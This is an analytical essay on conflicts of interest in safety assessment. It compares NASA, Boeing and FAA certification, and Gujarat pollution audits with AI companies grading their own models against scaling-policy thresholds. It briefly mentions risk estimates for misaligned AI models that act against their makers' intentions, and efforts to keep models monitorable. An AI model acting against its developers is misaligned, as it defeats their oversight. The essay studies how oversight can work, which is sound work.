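Diane Vaughan called what she found the normalisation of deviance, and it happened even though people followed the rules at every step. A shuttle returned with O-ring damage that its designers hadn't expected. Engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, that level of damage became the standard for judging later damage, which was sometimes worse.

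Feynman had criticised the same reasoning. Officials said the O-rings had a safety factor of three, because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made one fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its beams weren't supposed to crack at all.

The 24 successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. A run of 24 successes is almost certain if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000, but it would also happen 79% of the time at 1 in 100 and 8% of the time at 1 in 10. An AI company that has released several models without a disaster has learned just as little about whether one is very unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

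Vaughan found evidence against the claim that NASA managers had broken rules and overridden their engineers for years. The waivers of launch constraints that the commission treated as evasions were signed documents, which the rules required after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle parts too. The engineers who opposed the launch had written the earlier assessments that accepted O-ring damage, and they had once obtained a two-month delay. Of the fifteen working engineers on the call, the commission heard only the seven who opposed the launch, which gave it a one-sided picture.

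Her account is less convincing about the final night. She argues that when Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in 1985, NASA staff read the word as a routine category that applied to over 700 parts. But he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, in a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, and no official category required him to say that. Boisjoly objected to her explanation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

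The evidence favours Vaughan on the years before 1986. On the night before the launch, managers overrode engineers whose objections they had heard, though they probably believed the launch was safe. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice suggests that he was not indifferent to the danger. Even the call about rough seas fits her account, because NASA had a written guideline on sea conditions but none on joint temperature.

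In Vaughan's account, the schedule still affected what people worried about. One manager told her he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because losing a booster at sea cost money, whereas with the joints "we were just eroding O-rings". If the schedule led people to accept the damage, it distorted their assessments, even though they believed what they signed. Protecting dissenters could have helped on the night before the launch, but it would have done little in the years when the engineers agreed with their managers.

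In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had come to accept the strikes much as it had accepted O-ring damage. According to Jones, the accident board found that NASA's reforms after Challenger had been ineffective, partly because its safety staff still depended on other programmes for funding.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

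An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, whom Boeing calls authorised representatives. This makes sense because they know the aircraft far better than a government inspector could. But they have a conflict of interest, because Boeing pays their salaries while they check its designs on the regulator's behalf. The same conflict arises when a company pays an outside assessor.

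Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's flight-control software included a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Bad data from a single sensor triggered MCAS in each of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records for *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Some of the evidence points to deliberate concealment, which Vaughan did not find at NASA. According to CBS News, the committee's chairman said that Boeing staff had agreed in 2013 never to discuss MCAS outside the company. If Boeing had presented MCAS as a new system, the FAA might have required simulator training for pilots, which could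 have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

Boeing also did not share an unfavourable test result, though no rule required it to. Business Jet Traveler reports the committee's finding that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed four. One pilot's result doesn't establish an average, but it was a reason to run more tests. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee replied that this showed how flawed the regulations were.

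Delegation didn't bring these problems to light. AirInsight reports that the committee found several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). That share is worrying, though it measures how many felt pressure, not how many approved something they shouldn't have. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

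Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". More government inspectors would not have helped much in those cases, because the FAA's experts had already objected.

### Whether the remedies changed decisions

After Columbia, NASA created a separate technical authority, which lets engineers and safety staff appeal to people above the managers responsible for the schedule. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, writes that the authority made appeals easier and gave safety staff a more focused role in decisions about risk. However, the report is by NASA's safety office, which was judging its own reform, and Johnson names no launch that the authority stopped.

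In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the danger from foam. The administrator overruled them, and the flight was a success. Their objections had reached the person making the decision, which hadn't happened in 1986, but they didn't change his mind. In 2009 NASA delayed another launch by about a month while engineers investigated a problem with fuel valves. That is more encouraging, though NASA had also delayed launches for its engineers before Challenger. The shuttle's safe record after Columbia doesn't settle whether NASA had improved either. Even if each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of losing the shuttle, there was a 64% chance that all 22 remaining flights would return safely.

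Anonymous and confidential reporting has a weaker record in these cases. NASA set up a confidential safety hotline after Challenger, but it didn't prevent the loss of Columbia. After the first MAX crash, an American airline captain complained through a confidential reporting system that the aircraft's manual was badly inadequate, but the MAX kept flying until the second crash. Such channels can protect people who are afraid to speak, but Boisjoly had spoken openly, and the people who heard him did not pass his warning on.

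Congress reformed delegated certification in December 2020. The new law gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with delegated staff. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The law also set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying aircraft without modern crew-alerting systems. When two new versions of the MAX were about to miss it, Congress exempted them in return for some added safety features. Neither the findings nor the exemption shows that the reform has led any delegated employee to refuse an approval they would otherwise have given.

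The shuttle programme before Challenger provides the best evidence of a check that worked. An independent group tested the shuttle's flight software as though it were a sceptical customer, and NASA judged the software's safety only by how it performed in those tests. Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards in this work. The group had discovered serious errors only about six times, and the programme investigated the origin of each one. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

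## AI companies judging their own models

The space shuttle's software testers could be strict because they were independent of the programmers whose work they checked. An AI company usually builds the model, sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and picks the release date. It knows more about the model than anyone else but also has the most to lose from a bad result.

### From test results to a release decision

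Suppose a company has promised extra security for any model that could replace its research staff. Before a launch, employees make several decisions, and a manager who wants to launch on time could influence any of them.

| Step | What the company decides | How pressure can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Write the threshold | How much ability is dangerous | Managers set the line just beyond the next model |
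| Choose the tests | Which tasks stand in for the danger | Staff choose tasks that the model will probably fail |
| Run the tests | How long and how hard to try | A launch date cuts the work short |
| Interpret the results | Whether a score near the line counts as crossing it | Managers demand more proof of danger than of safety |
| Decide on release | Which safeguards are enough | The people deciding also answer for revenue |
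| Publish | What outsiders learn | Editors cut the doubts |

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a test called CoBench, which measures the share of research problems already solved by its staff whose root cause a model can find. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and that, in Anthropic's own judgement, a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved reliably. If Anthropic had started with 100 problems and removed 40 of these, a model that could solve those 40 and 62.8% of the rest would have solved about 78 of the original 100. Removing easy problems is normal, because they no longer distinguish between models, but a reader could easily mistake 62.8% for the share of all research problems that the model can handle.

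Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show whether they are getting more dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had reached this point. The company then has to rely on softer evidence, such as surveys of its own staff. When METR reviewed the same part of the February report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The error was probably accidental, but it favoured the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, as it thought the report's own evidence was inadequate.

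Senior managers usually make the final decision. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one for the August report, although METR reviewed a section under a separate arrangement.

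A check before release can also come too late, because a company may use a model internally first or never release it at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2. Anthropic reviews such models before its staff use them widely, but it says this review has a "much shorter duration". The review consists mostly of discussions among senior people and relies on results from earlier versions of the model.

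### Had AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of them concerns AI that speeds up the development of more AI, which could leave the company and everyone else too little time to deal with the dangers of each new model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

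1. It observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve at least twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The extra speed is plausibly due to AI, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the baseline. Suppose a company's index of model ability now rises by 30 points a year. Before AI was much help, it rose by 15 points a year on average, and its fastest sustained rate was 17 points a year. The pace has doubled compared with the average, but it has risen by a factor of only about 1.8 compared with the fastest rate.

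The measured speedup also depends on when the faster period is assumed to start. Anthropic's April 2026 figures for Mythos Preview showed the company's index rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. Even the higher figure would not settle the matter, because of the second condition. Anthropic believed that AI assistance had not caused the jump in ability that produced Mythos.

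Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered models up to 15 July. In it, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that Anthropic showed METR. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

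METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

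| Who judged | Judgement about the models of mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in public | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic, in private | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| METR, from one indicator | 1.97 |
| METR, overall | Low risk, but the threshold plausibly crossed |

All four judgements could be honest, since nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. Suppose Anthropic's overall estimate had been 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3. Under a normal distribution, there would be a 46% chance that the true factor was at least two. If the company had good reason to think its estimate was too high, the chance might be 35%. "Not yet" would still be the company's best guess, but that guess could easily be wrong.

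How sure the company needs to be that it has crossed the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Anthropic describes it as "a potential early warning", because the danger the company fears most is a far larger acceleration. If acting too late would do three times as much harm as acting too early, the company should act as soon as the chance that it has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so a 35% chance would be enough.

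AI companies have followed this kind of rule before. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, but it released the model with stricter protections because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to the pace of its research, its private view that a factor above two was plausible would have been enough to trigger the rule.

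Anthropic had a reason not to declare the threshold crossed in August, because doing so would have meant admitting that it was behind on its own safety plan. It had planned to complete several projects by the time the threshold was crossed, including ambitious security research and a system for logging and checking all critical AI development. Mowshowitz thinks it was not close to finishing all of them.

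But Anthropic gave METR the private version knowing that METR would publish a review, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to hide something. It has also publicised how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months.

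Anthropic also had a commercial reason for withholding exact figures, because rivals could use them to judge how fast it was moving. This is a weaker reason for leaving out the possibility that the factor was above two, since admitting this would have revealed little more than saying "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

Most likely, Anthropic honestly believed the factor was a little below two, and its public wording hid how unsure it was. The gap between the private and public versions is good evidence of a small distortion in how much confidence Anthropic expressed. Even a small distortion matters here, because factors of 1.97 and 2.03 mean practically the same speed, but only the second crosses the threshold. A single estimate just under the threshold can't show whether Anthropic's estimates tend to cluster there, but readers could check if it published its central estimate in every report.

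Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites later public estimates from Anthropic that rose from a speed-up of at least 1.5, in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, to about 1.7 in a later document. The September figure is lower than the private estimate from August, but it is a minimum, so the two are compatible, and they may measure different things. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at about twice the earlier rate, though Anthropic redacted much of the assessment's evidence.

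Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote in reply to METR's assessment that he agreed with many of its conclusions. He said AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

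### Less time for testing, and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and one tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

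That reply could be partly right. Suppose testers have a 2% chance of finding a hidden danger on any given day. Their chance of finding it is 18% over ten days and 91% over 120. If automation lets them do five days' work in one, their chance over ten days rises to 64%. Automation would make up for much of the lost time, but not all. It also helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought to test for. Finding an unexpected one may take people with time to explore.

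Outside testers still get little time with some models. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access (METR, 2026). METR could run only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. This information made the short test more useful, but it also meant that METR's judgement rested largely on the company's own measurements.

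Some companies have released models before publishing their safety findings. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety document about three weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public that March but called the release experimental, and it published a short account of its testing in April. OpenAI published no separate safety document for GPT-4.1, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. A company can use labels like "experimental" and "not frontier" to get around a promise to publish safety findings without openly breaking it.

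California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they release it. The law sets no minimum time for testing, so a company that rushes its tests can still comply by publishing the report on time.

A risk report can also be out of date by the time anyone checks it. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. If research had doubled in speed, that gap equaled almost eight months of progress at the old pace.

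### Rewriting the rules

A company that wrote its own threshold can also change it. If the company announces the change, this doesn't distort the evidence, because it only alters what the company has promised to do. But a company under pressure may find it easier to change a threshold than to misreport a test.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could hold up a release. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for users and for the models' behaviour.

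Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It argued that some protections do society little good unless every developer of similarly capable models has them. For example, protecting one company's model from theft helps little if criminals can steal an equally capable one from a competitor.

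Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped a promise to hold back models whose dangers it could not adequately guard against, whatever its rivals did. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors pressed ahead. The revision also introduced the regular risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain its actions.

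The companies are right that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while three careless ones continue. But clauses of this kind can also trigger one another. Suppose three companies each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival abandons it. If one drops it, the other two are released from their promises, even though both would have kept the safeguard if everyone else had. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than its rival's, but they could still end up much weaker than they were at the start. The company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable.

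Timing is the best clue to whether a company revised a safety rule in response to pressure. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter protections, it removed some insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. The narrower rule may have been more realistic, because stopping a sophisticated insider is extremely hard, but the company could have changed the rule for that reason long before it was about to apply.

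The July 2026 revision has the same problem. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research that month, and the August report's assessment against the threshold is dated the same month. Mowshowitz thought the new wording was harder to follow but acceptable. He worried more about the threshold for new biological weapons, which now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts and so could miss models that help in other ways.

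Mowshowitz expects leading companies to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the line even if it technically hasn't. He thinks companies should be able to relax a bad rule, but should need much stronger reasons to do so when a model is about to trigger it. Otherwise they lose the main benefit of deciding in advance, which is that nobody can argue with the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

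California's SB 53 provides a modest check. A large developer that makes a material change to its published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval before the change takes effect. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be exempt. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for companies of this size.

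### OpenAI's economic research

Pressure can affect research on jobs as well as tests for weapons risks. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, while favouring positive findings. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

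After that departure, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI was not only a research institution, and that people expected it to take responsibility for the effects of technology it had released. OpenAI told *Wired* that it had hired its first chief economist and broadened its research, which it said included the disruption AI might cause.

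Kwon's argument is a reason for OpenAI to do more about harm to workers, but not to publish less about it, since a company that wants to build solutions needs to know how big the problem is. But research managers reject papers for many good reasons, and an author may mistake a fair rejection for censorship. The strongest evidence of censorship would be a finished study that OpenAI shelved, along with the reviewers' comments on it. *Wired* relied on accounts from people who knew the team, so its report is better evidence that researchers felt pressure than that OpenAI suppressed any particular result.

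### Staff who object

Employees can expose a distorted report because they see the tests before anyone edits the conclusion. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which gave them a strong reason to stay silent. After Vox published the terms, chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released former employees from the promise.

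The same year, disputes over whether OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety became public. Jan Leike, who had led one of its safety teams, said when he left that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish work on the risks of very advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

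The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers after removing sensitive details.

In a similar dispute in October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what the three had done.

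Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. They also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging others from disagreeing openly. Balesni believes the company fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

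The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, and an employee can break one with good intentions. The firings would look like ordinary discipline if OpenAI had also dismissed people for sharing equally sensitive material with a supplier or business partner, and more like punishment for helping an evaluator if it had let such cases pass. OpenAI has not cut METR off, and it named METR as one of its embedded partners in November. But an embedded evaluator learns much of what it knows by talking to employees, who have had reason to say less since October.

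SB 53 gives legal protection to AI workers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting, with reasonable cause, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

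The law makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee for legitimate reasons even without the report. That is a higher standard than employers usually face in civil cases.

The law probably covers the three researchers' jobs, but METR is not on the list of people they could safely report to. If OpenAI fired Korbak for what he told METR, this part of SB 53 may not help him. It also offers little protection to an employee who thinks a report is overconfident. Someone who objected to "not yet by a factor of 2" would struggle to argue that the wording is a specific and substantial danger to the public. Legislators could close the first gap by adding evaluators invited by the company to the list, with limits on what staff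 may share with them.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Cotra notes that in its filing for the listing earlier that month, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That is more candid than its public wording in August. Part of the difference is that research had sped up since then, but the law also gave the company a reason to be frank. American securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, even unintentional ones. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, but they seldom sue over excessive warnings.

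The legal pressure therefore favours disclosure, but securities law protects investors, so a danger that would mainly harm other people matters in a securities case only if a reasonable investor would care about it. Companies also tend to respond to the threat of lawsuits with long lists of everything that might go wrong. These satisfy the lawyers, but readers can't tell from them which risks are likely.

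A stock market listing may give an AI company another reason to exaggerate how fast its research is moving while playing down the danger, even though the danger comes largely from the speed. Investors may welcome news that AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, because it suggests better products sooner, but they are less likely to welcome news that the company must delay a model to finish its security work. Staff who own shares can also see how a worrying report affects their savings on the day it comes out.

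Employees gain another legal protection from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An Anthropic employee who reasonably believed the company had misled investors about a threshold could now rely on this law as well as SB 53, and under Sarbanes-Oxley would not have to show a danger to the public.

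American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by saying a risk might happen when it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue such a claim against Google's parent company over a security flaw the company had found but not disclosed. If Cotra is right that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, the phrase "may imminently meet" would raise the same question of whether investors were misled. A court would then have to use Anthropic's own definition to decide what counts as twice as fast.

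## When the assessed party chooses and pays the assessor

When people doubt an AI company's own reports, the company can hire an outsider to check them. But if the company chooses and pays the outsider, an arrangement called the client-pays model, the outsider also stands to lose from a bad result. Most company audits and bond ratings use this model, as do many drug trials, so researchers have a long record to study.

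The client's money can affect a report in three ways: through the choice of a lenient assessor, the assessor's fear of losing the next contract, and the assessor's income from other services to the same client. Suppose an AI company can choose from ten evaluators, two of whom rarely find anything wrong. If it hires one of those two, it will probably get a mild report without influencing anyone. As with Team B, the choice of assessor would largely determine the conclusion. If it hires one of the other eight, that evaluator may soften its findings to be hired again next year. The evaluator has even more reason to do so if it earns $1 million a year from evaluating the company and another $5 million from advising it on security.

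These problems need different remedies. If a regulator picked the evaluator at random, the company could no longer choose a lenient one or drop a strict one, but it could still offer the evaluator consulting work. A ban on consulting work would still let the company choose its evaluator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on such remedies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 it has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The rules looked strict because the state regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

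Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that gave a figure had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. For 233 of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

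1. A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

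The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

The legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings just under that limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-checks just under the limit |
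|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| A random draw | 39% | 14% |

Where plants chose their auditors, only 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the readings engineers took in back-checks. Only the auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, so the bunching didn't come from plants cleaning up just enough to comply, or from the government setting the limit where most plants already were. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, apparently because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a low one.

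Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

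Pollution also fell, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest evaluation of an AI model may similarly change little if nobody will delay a release because of it.

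### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system received all the changes together. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The bonuses are a partial exception because they started a year after the other changes. The pollution levels that assigned auditors reported had been falling, then jumped when the bonuses began, while nothing similar happened at the other plants. That suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks helped too. Once the engineers began visiting plants outside the new system, auditors became more accurate at such plants just after their work at one had been checked.

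Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If the regulator only raised the fee, an auditor could keep the extra money and still write a false report. If it only added back-checks, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them. If it assigned auditors at random but kept the old price, an honest auditor would lose money on every visit. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, so a government that copied only one part couldn't count on anything like an 80% fall in false reports.

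### Whether the reform lasted

The experiment ended after two years, and the researchers warned that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat adopted a version of the reform statewide. J-PAL describes a system in which software assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. It does not mention back-checks or bonuses. Random assignment lasted at least five years, since plants were to expect their auditors "through randomization" under an official order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

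It is less clear that the auditors stayed honest. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on Gujarat's air pollution, examines environmental audits of 26 industrial sites. The air readings in those audits didn't match those from automatic monitors and the regulator's inspections. That could mean false reporting, but pollution also varies from day to day. Only new back-checks could settle the question. The public couldn't look into it because the state didn't publish the audits.

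The regulator had also become less able to check anyone's work. It took 19,567 pollution samples in 2007–08 and 24,542 in 2019–20, while the number of sites with permits more than tripled, so samples per site fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts. A random draw costs little to run once the software exists, but repeat measurements need staff every year, which makes them easier to cut.

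India's national government included the same random draw in its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits, and that an official's report prevails over an auditor's when they conflict. Giving priority to the official's report protects against a bribed auditor, but it also lets an official overrule an honest one. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the scheme still needs a pooled fee, so that plants don't pay their auditors directly. At the end of 2025 the environment ministry was still selecting an organisation to run the scheme.

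### Bond ratings in the 1970s

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors used to pay for these grades. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but borrowers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it gave lower ratings than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose to match Moody's. A stronger economy can't easily explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

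The average rise, about a fifth of a rating category, lowered the borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year on a typical bond. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please valuable clients.

A more favourable explanation is that borrowers who pay for a rating may give the agency more information, which may reduce its need to be cautious. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were too low. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging borrowers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid.

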